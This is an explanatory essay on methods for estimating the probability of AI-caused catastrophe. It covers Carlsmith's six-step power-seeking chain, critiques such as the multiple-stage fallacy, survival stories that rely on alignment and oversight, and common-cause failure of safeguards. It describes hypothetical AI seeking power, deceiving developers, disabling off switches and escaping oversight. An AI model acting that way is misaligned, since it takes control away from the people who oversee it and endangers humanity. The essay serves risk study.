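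### What AI researchers put under "other"

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked AI safety and governance researchers to divide probability among the entries on a list. They sent the survey to 135 people in August 2020, and 75 replied. The researchers were to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the one:

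- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Several AI systems, which developers have accidentally trained to seek influence, cause humans to die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence.
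- AI developments make a war between humans possible or worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI, outside such a war.
- Something else happens.

The median answers for the five named scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "something else" was 20%. The means were 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "something else".

Respondents disagreed a lot despite these similar averages. Almost all of them (96%) gave at least one scenario 10% or less, but every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. They also reported low confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (the certainty one has about a fair die).

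The medians also don't make a usable breakdown. The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems escape control or pursue the wrong goals. But the medians for each scenario add up to no more than 37.5%, because the median respondent can be a different person for each one. An estimator who wants parts that add up can use one person's answers or the means.

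The survey had trouble with overlap too. Its wording separated some scenarios, for instance by excluding war from misuse, but Clarke and colleagues later acknowledged problems keeping the scenarios mutually exclusive. Their definition of the catastrophe was also very broad, covering any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war that a safe advanced AI would have prevented had someone built it in time. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases but couldn't tell whether respondents had read the question that way.

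Even so, the share for "something else" is a useful warning. Specialists considering the best-known scenarios of the time still thought there was a substantial chance that the real catastrophe wouldn't be on the list. Some described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up. Almost all of the named scenarios except the first had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. The car experiment suggests that even 20% may be too low, though specialists with their own scenarios in mind may be less prone to the error than students thinking about cars.

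### Working with a residual category

The survey's "something else" is a share of catastrophes, but an estimator can also set aside a share of all possible futures, good and bad. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, did this in a reply to Christiano's 2023 post. He gave a 33% chance that what happens won't fit any of his categories well. He described this as "Knightian uncertainty", an economics term for uncertainty that people can't reliably put numbers on.

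That leaves 67% for the futures he could describe. Within that share, he gave 10% to an existential catastrophe from misuse. For the rest, he asked whether people would solve the problem of aligning AI before AI became able to take over the world. He gave 60% to alignment coming first and 40% to takeover coming first. The figures work out as follows:

- Misuse: 67% × 10% = 6.7%
- Takeover: 67% × 90% × 40% = 24.1%
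- Good outcome: 67% × 90% × 60% = 36.2%
- Unknown: 33%

Takeover and misuse together come to about 31%, a total Ngo labelled "doom". He put the chance that everyone dies lower, at 15% to 20%, because he thought many people would live reasonably well in about half of the takeovers.

Ngo's full p(doom) depends on how many of the unknown futures are catastrophes. Quoting the 31% as his p(doom) would assume that none of them are, which he didn't claim.

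| Share of unknown futures that are catastrophic | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 46%, the same as for the futures he described | 46% |
| All | 64% |

The survey offers a rough way to choose between these rows. Its respondents thought unlisted scenarios would make up 20% to 25% of all catastrophes. To match that share, 23% to 31% of Ngo's unknown futures would have to be catastrophic, which would put the total at about 39% to 41%. The comparison is loose, because the survey used a different list of scenarios and a different definition of catastrophe, and Ngo called his own sketch "deliberately quite basic". But anyone who sets aside a residual category has to estimate how dangerous it is, because leaving it out of the total treats its risk as zero.

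## Multiplying the steps of a single pathway

With a list of pathways settled, an estimator needs a probability for each one. A common way to get it is to treat the pathway as a chain of steps and multiply their conditional probabilities. For four steps, the "and" rule becomes

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C).

This is true of any four events, independent or not. But several critics think people who use it to estimate AI risk get answers that are far too low.

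Most of the dispute is about Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in which he split a single pathway into six steps and estimated a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022. The report is still a good test of the method because more than 30 people have since put their own numbers on his steps.

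### Carlsmith's six steps

In this pathway, AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have, and people permanently lose control. Carlsmith considers only systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

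| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
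| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Step 3 compares how hard it is to build safe and unsafe systems, because a company that can easily build a safe system has little reason to release a dangerous one. The danger arises when safe systems are much harder to build and unsafe ones still look good enough to use, perhaps because they behave well during testing.

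The probabilities in the middle column depend on their conditions. The 40% at step 5 is Carlsmith's probability that AI would disempower humanity if power-seeking AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage. That much damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and still far short of ending human control. His overall probability of disempowerment was 5.4%, shown in the last column.

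Carlsmith was unsure of these numbers. When he put in low and high values for each step, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regarded the total as a lower bound, because a power-seeking system could cause a catastrophe even if some of the steps were false. For example, someone might build one out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would have added a percentage point or two for such cases. The estimate also excludes misuse of AI by people, so the 5% covers only part of one pathway on a full list.

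The note that raised the total to more than 10% does not give new figures for the steps, but quite small changes would be enough to reach it. Raising step 3 from 40% to 55%, step 4 from 65% to 75% and step 5 from 40% to 55% gives 11%. The 65% at step 1 is probably the most outdated figure, given how far AI has come since 2021. Carlsmith invited readers to substitute their own forecast there, and anyone who now treats step 1 as certain gets 7.9% with his other numbers unchanged.

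### Where governance and competition come in

None of the six steps is about regulation or rivalry by name, but both affect the numbers in the middle of the chain.

At step 3, whether a risky system looks "attractive to deploy" depends partly on what would happen to the company that deployed it. Carlsmith expected regulation, legal liability and public backlash to make deployment less attractive, but he expected competition and differences in how careful developers are to make it more attractive.

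Step 4 requires a failure to learn from smaller accidents. Carlsmith expected a good number of these before any trillion-dollar disaster, and thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to respond. But he was pessimistic about international coordination. He thought the less responsible developers would go ahead despite the risk, and others would feel pressure to do the same.

Step 5 concerns whether the world can correct a problem that is already severe. Competition affects this step too. If making a system safe is expensive or greatly reduces its performance, careful developers fall behind careless ones, and so do people trying to use safe AI to defend against dangerous AI.

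Readers therefore can't tell from the table how much of the risk is due to bad governance, and a change in governance should change several numbers together. If an estimator thinks good regulation would cut steps 3, 4 and 5 by a quarter each, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.2%. If the estimator adjusts step 4 but forgets the other two, the total falls only to 3.9%.

### The superforecasters' three answers

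Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of superforecasters about the same six steps. They worked alone in September 2022, then discussed the questions as a team with additional colleagues, and gave their final answers in May 2023. Open Philanthropy paid for the project. Carlsmith compared the group's median answers with his own in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

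| Step | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's product is about 25 times the superforecasters', and almost all of the difference comes from the last two steps. The first four steps, which give the probability of the trillion-dollar disaster, multiply to 14% for Carlsmith and 10% for the superforecasters. Carlsmith considers step 6 substantially a question of ethics, since it concerns how bad it would be for AI systems to hold power permanently in place of humans. With his 95% at step 6, the superforecasters' product would be 0.5%.

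When Good Judgment asked the group directly for the chance that all six steps would happen by 2070, the median answer was 1%, not 0.2%. The median answer to a supplementary question about the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI was 6%.

The first gap, between 0.2% and 1%, may arise because the product of the median estimates for each step can differ from the median of the forecasters' own products. In this invented example, three forecasters each estimate two steps and multiply their estimates correctly.

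| | Step 1 | Step 2, given step 1 | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The median estimate for the two steps together is 10%, but multiplying the medians for the separate steps gives 1%, even though nobody has made a mistake. A and B each have only one of the two doubts, and multiplying the medians combines them as if one person had both.

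The error went the other way in the first round of the superforecasters' project. In September 2022, their median estimates for the six steps were 67.5%, 85%, 50%, 30%, 13.5% and 76.5%, which multiply to 0.9%. Their median direct estimate of the overall probability was 0.3%.

Some individuals' answers were inconsistent as well. More than half of the 21 people in the first round gave an overall figure that roughly matched the product of their own steps. But one gave 67.5%, 72%, 70%, 7%, 5% and 6%, which multiply to 0.007%, and then put the overall chance at 5%. This forecaster seems to have estimated the last three numbers without assuming that the earlier steps had happened. If so, multiplying them counts the same doubts several times, and the 5% is a much better guide to what the person believed.

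The superforecasters gave the 6% estimate in answer to a different question. They were asked to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, exists by 2070, and to estimate the chance that loss of control over it would cause human extinction, or drastically reduce humanity's potential, by 2200. Unlike the 1% question, this one is conditional on AGI arriving, covers another 130 years, and doesn't require the catastrophe to pass through Carlsmith's six steps.

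The group gave AGI a 40% chance of existing by 2070. Multiplying 40% by 6% removes the assumption and leaves about 2.4%, though this again combines medians. The longer deadline and the extra routes could plausibly account for the rest of the difference from 1%, but the answers don't show how much each contributed. The answers may also fit together poorly, since the same group gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070, twice the figure for AGI. Carlsmith noted that the two figures are compatible because the definitions differ, but he wasn't sure they differ enough to justify so large a gap.

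The exercise made Carlsmith only somewhat more sceptical of his own estimate, because the written arguments hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how much to trust superforecasters on questions that will take decades to resolve.

### Similar totals for opposite reasons

Carlsmith also received reviews from 12 philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

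Two of the reviewers arrived at about 2%. The philosopher David Wallace gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being possible by 2070, but thought a trillion-dollar disaster was 95% likely if the first three steps happened. An anonymous reviewer put the same two probabilities at 90% and 10%. News of a sudden advance in AI should greatly alarm Wallace but barely affect the anonymous reviewer, who already expected it.

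### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, warns against this whole style of estimate. Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying. He blames three errors:

- People estimate the later stages without fully imagining a world in which the earlier ones have happened.
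- They forget that there may be other ways to reach the outcome.
- They avoid very high probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the total.

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: a free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, a winnowing of candidates, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each one, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

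By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75%. Trump won the nomination.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose that in 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was an exceptionally strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage. Otherwise he was an ordinary candidate, with a 40% chance at each. His chance of passing the first stage was then 10% × 90% + 90% × 40%, or 45%. An analyst who used 45% for all six stages would give him a 0.8% chance of the nomination.

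The correct answer is 10% × 0.9⁶ + 90% × 0.4⁶, or 5.7%, which is seven times as high. Once Trump has passed four stages, the chance that he is the strong candidate has risen from 10% to 74%, because an ordinary candidate would rarely have got that far. His chance of passing the last two stages is then 64%. In this model, a low estimate in 2015 and a high one in March are both right. The analyst's mistake is in the probability of passing the later stages given that Trump has passed the earlier ones.

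The *Multiple stage fallacy* entry likewise allows that Silver's low starting figure might have been reasonable, and treats the 50% for the final stages as the more likely mistake. Trump's win can't settle whether 2% was too low, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Silver later raised the figure, and Fortune (2016) reports that he gave Trump 12% or 13% in early January. The four remaining stages at 50% each would have implied about 6%, so by then he was no longer using his own stage-by-stage estimates. He later said that he had made "a big mistake", as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, and admitted that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model.

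Yudkowsky also criticized an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, of the chance that cryonics will work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out alternative routes because one seemed far more likely than the rest, and that he had wanted the answer to be high. A commenter pointed out how hard conditioning is in a model like Kaufman's, with about 30 probabilities. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen successfully and stay frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would make most of the later steps more likely.

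Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, still thinks the method is useful, because people have little to go on when they guess at a large uncertain event, and a model at least makes them think through the steps. He also argues that it helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do. Two examples of the method going wrong, one of them disputed, are weak evidence of how often it does. Tim van Gelder (2016), in *The multi-stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, discusses a reported error in the opposite direction, failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events.

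Poor conditioning and a reluctance to use high probabilities both put wrong values into a correct formula. Forgetting other routes is an error in the choice of steps. Even when every number in the chain is right, the product will be too low if people quote it as the chance of the outcome by any route.

### Whether six steps made Carlsmith's estimate too low

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the criticism to Carlsmith's report. He argued that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%, which produces about 1.5% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format.

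Carlsmith had already tried a three-step version. He assigned probabilities of 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. Soares assigned his own probabilities to the steps in both versions.

| | Three steps | Six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% × 35% × 20% = 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Soares | 85% × 95% × 95% = 77% | 85% × 100% × 90% × 95% × 95% × 100% = 69% |

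The longer version lowered Soares's answer by about eight percentage points, as he had predicted. Carlsmith's answer went up slightly. But their answers differ by more than 60 points with either version, so the number of steps can explain only a small part of the gap.

This is a weak test of Carlsmith's numbers, because he wrote the short version after months with the long one. He admitted that he had got used to thinking in six steps and that the exercise probably did little to remove any bias. Soares thought his numbers were too low, partly because he had not conditioned strongly enough. Still, Soares's 69% shows that a six-step estimate can be high if the person making it is willing to use high probabilities.

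In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith argued that some claims do depend on many things going a certain way. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone estimating the probability of that should split it into steps, because a single number that feels suitably cautious would hide how much the prediction assumes. Carlsmith made the same point in the report, arguing that direct forecasts have biases of their own, so showing that multiplication can mislead doesn't show that a direct forecast is better.

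Carlsmith also suggested that if one underlying factor makes several steps more likely, the estimator should add that factor as a step. In Silver's case, the added step would be whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, as in the model above. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates included a very rapid increase in AI capabilities and societies being generally incompetent at responding to danger. But he doubted that everything in his chain was connected. For example, how hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious link to how well governments react to accidents.

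Carlsmith and Soares differ most in their view of the world, and this is especially clear at step 5. The superforecasters gave it 5%, Carlsmith 40% and Soares 95%. Soares thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would very probably be able to kill everyone, so a disaster of intermediate size was unlikely. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. He wrote that Covid-19 had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics but had not led to a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

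Carlsmith found the Covid-19 example fairly compelling, but he also pointed to the strong public reaction to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. If an AI system tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people before being stopped, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an attack might change people's minds but didn't expect one to happen, because the AI would have to be just the right strength. Carlsmith was sympathetic to that point and said he had been thinking of revising step 5 to reflect it. Changing the format would not have settled these questions.

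### Many routes to disaster, or many to safety

In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires all six steps, so the failure of any one step prevents it. He restated the argument as a list of six ways for things to go well and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares replied that this was the same calculation. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, the original version gives a 1 in 64 chance of catastrophe, and the restated version gives a 63 in 64 chance of avoiding it.

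Soares thinks the real situation is closer to the reverse, with many routes to disaster and few to survival. To illustrate such an argument, he listed three things humanity might need to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture that takes safety seriously. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares stressed that the numbers were not his estimates.

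Carlsmith's answer was that this argument depends almost entirely on whether humanity needs all three. There is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold and has a 30% chance otherwise. The probability of survival is then 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%. The 30% is invented, but the example shows that a list of requirements for survival exaggerates the danger if some of them are optional. Carlsmith's list exaggerates safety in the same way if any of his six steps is optional. He had acknowledged that some were, but didn't think catastrophes that skipped a step made up more than half of the total risk from power-seeking AI.

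*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* argues that listing many separate routes to disaster has its own version of the multiple-stage fallacy. Six independent routes at 10% each give a 47% chance that at least one happens. If each should be 3%, the chance is 17%. Someone who dislikes giving very low probabilities will overestimate the overall risk in this format, and someone who dislikes giving very high ones will underestimate it in Carlsmith's format.

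An estimator can check the result by building one chain of steps for catastrophe and another for survival. If the two chains give 5% and 22.5%, they leave 72.5% unaccounted for, and tracing that gap should reveal a step that is not necessary or a number that is wrong.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, had a related complaint. He compared the problem to a strategy board game, where good players plan how to reach a winning position as well as how to survive the next turn. For AI, a winning position would be a stable state in which nobody is likely to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland thought that Carlsmith's steps lead people to ask whether one AI system, or one group of systems, will go wrong, and to forget how many developers there may be. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that takes over, the chance that at least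 one does is 64%. Lifland's own numbers for the six steps came to 30%, and he put the risk from all AI-related existential catastrophes at 35% to 40%.

Carlsmith agreed that the report could have made the need for such a state clearer. But he thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general was too broad, because it would include the misuse of safe AI, disappointing but tolerable futures, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that those were outside the report's scope, but still thought it was important to know which states would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

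Lifland's objection and Soares's argument about survival both concern the choice of steps, so correcting Carlsmith's percentages one at a time would not answer them. Lifland's objection is especially strong because of the 2070 deadline. In 35% of Carlsmith's futures, APS systems are not yet possible by then, and in another 13% they are possible but nobody has a strong incentive to build them. These make up about half of the futures in which humanity avoids the catastrophe. In some of them, people may never face the problem, but in others they will face it after 2070.

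## Multiplying the chances that safeguards fail

An estimator can list the things that might prevent a catastrophe, instead of the steps that lead to one, and multiply the chances that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed.

Safety engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an accident gets through only where the holes line up. If each of four safeguards has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 90% chance, the chance that all four fail is about 66%.

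### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use this method to estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity. They describe four ways to survive:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
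- Oversight: some of these systems do have such goals, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They look a few thousand years ahead, so their results aren't directly comparable with forecasts for 2070 or 2100. Their definition of destruction is also unusual. It includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity would count as surviving if AI took political control but left people largely free in their own lives.

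The stories can overlap, since humanity might ban research that would have failed anyway. Conditional probabilities account for this overlap. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. Humanity is saved if any coin lands heads, and tosses the next coin only after tails. The estimator only needs to know how likely each coin is to land tails if humanity has to toss it.

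They work through five sets of invented numbers. The middle columns show the chance that each story works if the earlier ones have failed.

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
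| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a difference in the chance of survival. That chance is 99.99% for the strong optimist and 34% for the pessimist, a ratio of about three. They also consider someone who gives each story between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, and put that person's risk at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be 32% (0.75⁴).

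They conclude that the risk is at least about 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. Extremely powerful AI then has at least a 20% chance of arriving, and keeping the total risk below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works. They think their objections to those two stories make that much confidence hard to justify. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the 80% figure. Someone who gave the plateaus a 95% chance could estimate the total risk at below 5% while being very pessimistic about everything else.

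### Which stories are technical and which depend on governance

A technical plateau would not require governments or companies to act, because it depends on how hard the science is. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that one will happen, because AI has improved predictably with more computing power and may speed up its own development. They add that AI wouldn't have to be smarter than people to be dangerous, since millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and weapons might be enough.

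The cultural plateau story depends on governance. Decision-makers would have to believe that AI's danger outweighs its benefits, and rivals would have to stop developing it together. Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could cause this if it was clearly AI's fault and developers couldn't dismiss it as an easily fixed bug. They cite the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships. But cars kill more than a million people a year and haven't been banned, and none of the precedents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

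Alignment is mainly a technical problem. AI wouldn't need to be benevolent as long as it had no reason to destroy humanity, but it may still compete with people for resources and control. Commercial incentives also matter, because if a company built an AI that left for space and ignored everyone, its engineers would go back to work on one they could use.

Oversight combines technical tools with people and rules. It needs ways to detect a dangerous system and shut it down, and operators who notice the warning and act on it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that even small risks accumulate over thousands of years. For example, a constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 63% over a thousand years. They also expect developers with safe systems to keep making those systems more powerful until they are no longer safe.

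The line between technical and governance stories is blurry. If AI research stalls because nobody will fund it, Cappelen and colleagues accept calling that either a technical or a cultural plateau. The choice of label doesn't affect the overall risk estimate, but it does affect any claim about how much of humanity's safety comes from governance.

### The same arithmetic as a chain of steps

A list of safeguards uses the same formula as Carlsmith's chain of steps, but the two feel different because people tend to doubt whichever story they are given. They doubt that disaster will happen when they read the steps leading to it, but when they read a list of ways we might survive, they doubt that those would work.

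Suppose someone gives any speculative claim about future AI a 30% chance of being true. If they are shown four steps that must all happen for disaster to occur, they estimate its probability at 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If they are instead shown four ways humanity might survive, they give each a 30% chance of working, and so a 70% chance of failing. They then estimate the probability of disaster at 0.7⁴, or 24%, which is about 30 times higher even though they treated every claim the same way.

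Cappelen and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, because it puts the burden on sceptics to explain how humanity will survive. That is a reasonable reply to people who only criticise stories of disaster. But a probability estimate shouldn't treat either outcome as the default. The chance that a safeguard works and the chance that it fails must add up to 100%, so it is useful to estimate each separately and check that they do. Estimates of 30% for both, for example, would be inconsistent.

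The list of safeguards also needs a residual category, and leaving it out here makes the risk look too high. Cappelen and colleagues mention survival through extraordinary luck or a stalemate between hostile AI systems. They treat these as special cases and doubt that luck would hold for long, but suggest readers could add an entry for other survival stories. If that entry had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, the pessimist's estimate would fall from 66% to 52%.

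### When safeguards fail together

People who estimate each safeguard's chance of failure separately and then multiply the results are assuming that the failures are independent. Jackson and colleagues note that simpler risk models, including some used in cybersecurity, often treat their variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

Reactor engineers have a simple correction for this, the beta-factor model, which the reliability engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the mid-1970s. Let Q be the chance that any one layer of protection fails, and let β be the share of those failures that come from a cause that disables every layer at once. When failures are fairly rare, the chance that all n layers fail is about

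βQ + ((1 − β)Q)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that every layer fails separately. With four layers, Q = 10% and β = 10%, the first term is 1% and the second is 0.09⁴, or about 0.007%. The total is about 1%, which is 100 times the 0.01% it would be if the layers failed independently.

| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 10% |
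|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |

In this model, the third and fourth layers add very little protection. Halving β would roughly halve the four-layer risk, but adding layers without reducing β could not bring it below 1%.

The table also shows how much each failure raises the probability that the next layer fails. The first layer fails 10% of the time. The second fails 18% of the time when the first has failed, the third 59% of the time when the first two have failed, and the fourth 94% of the time when the first three have failed. Once three layers have failed, a shared cause is by far the most likely explanation, and it will almost certainly have disabled the fourth as well.

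Dependence between the layers raises optimists' risk estimates by the largest factor. When each layer has a 50% chance of failing, a β of 10% raises the joint risk only from 6% to about 10%, and when each has a 90% chance, it makes almost no difference. (These figures use the exact formula, because the version above is inaccurate at such high failure rates.) The strong optimist's 0.01% is therefore the least secure number in Cappelen and colleagues' table. It requires oversight to still have a 90% chance of working in a world where the science had proved feasible, the ban had failed and the AI had turned out hostile.

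### The Browns Ferry fire

On 22 March 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were checking for air leaks around cables passing through a wall. They used a candle, because a draught would make the flame flicker. The flame ignited the foam that sealed the gap around the cables, and the fire burned for about seven hours, damaging more than 1,600 cables.

The plant had several emergency cooling systems so that it could cope if one failed. But cables for these systems ran close together, and the fire knocked out all emergency core cooling for one of the two operating reactors. The operators used pumps that weren't part of the emergency systems to keep the core covered with water. The core was undamaged, and the fire caused no radioactive release.

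The shared weakness was in the cables, not the emergency pumps, so an analyst who multiplied the pumps' failure rates would have missed this danger. A diagram with one box per cooling system might not show the cables.

### Competition as a shared cause

Competitive pressure is an obvious candidate for a common cause of failure across AI safeguards. Cappelen and colleagues argue that it makes a ban harder to agree on, and that the drive for useful and powerful systems works against both alignment and oversight. These arguments are hard to reconcile with their description of the challenges facing each survival story as "structurally independent" of the others. They acknowledge some overlap between alignment and oversight, since an AI in conflict with humanity would also be harder to control.

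A failed ban is evidence that the later safeguards are more likely to fail. If rivalry was strong enough to prevent the ban, it is probably also strong enough to make companies rush their safety work. The estimator should therefore use higher failure rates for alignment and oversight than if they didn't know the ban had failed.

Nobody knows what β should be for AI. Reactor analysts can study decades of records of failed pumps and generators, and they often start from a β of about 10%, but there are no comparable records of AI catastrophes. The beta-factor model was also designed for similar components, such as identical generators, and a treaty has little in common with a tool for reading an AI's internal states. That difference suggests a lower β, but the same few companies may be responsible for most of the safeguards and face the same rivals, which suggests a higher one. With four layers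 that each fail 10% of the time, a β of 1% gives a joint risk of about 0.11%, and a β of 30% gives about 3%. It makes more sense to report that range than a single value, which would hide the uncertainty.

The model also assumes that a shared cause disables all four layers, although a real one might disable only two. A Bayesian network, a diagram that specifies how the probability of each event depends on others, can represent such cases. Jackson and colleagues favour these networks for showing dependence but warn that it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers for them from experts.

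Safeguards can also work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a case in which better oversight makes a ban on AI research less likely. In 2030, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

For example, suppose a ban has a 70% chance of failing, and oversight then has a 60% chance of failing. The chance that both fail is 42%. If a new technology cuts oversight's chance of failing to 50% but raises the ban's to 90%, the chance that both fail rises to 45%. Cappelen and colleagues don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. Preventing any one accident may barely affect the chance of a ban, and the accident itself would do harm. They suggest that safety advocates also prepare to use accidents, or near misses,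 to win support for a ban.

### A bow-tie estimate of 12.8%

A June 2026 preprint combined six threats, each with its own safeguards, and estimated a 12.8% chance that people lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The 90% interval was only 11.3% to 14.4%. The method uses a bow-tie diagram, with the bad event in the middle, a fault tree of its causes on the left and an event tree of its consequences on the right.

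On the left, each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers. Multiplying the starting probability by the chance that each barrier fails gives the risk from that threat.

| Threat | Starting probability | Barriers, with the chance that each fails | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | Containment 60%, limits on computing power 40%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
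| AI seeks power | 18% | Tests and audits 50%, international rules 55%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
| AI's bad goals become permanent | 12% | Reviews of its goals 55%, monitoring 50%, alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| AI disables its off switches | 14% | Hardware failsafes 65%, backup switches 60%, limits on computing power 40% | 2.2% |
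| People misuse AI | 10% | Vetting and licences 45%, international rules 55% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the risks add up to 12.4%. The preprint then gives every input a low, a most likely and a high value. For instance, its range for containment failure is 50% to 70%. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this 1,000 times. The median total is slightly above 12.4% because several ranges extend further above the most likely value than below it.

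Each of the simulation's 1,000 runs produces a probability, not a possible future, and the interval shows how much that probability changes as the inputs vary within their ranges. The interval is narrow mostly because the program draws each input independently, so a high draw for one tends to offset a low draw for another.

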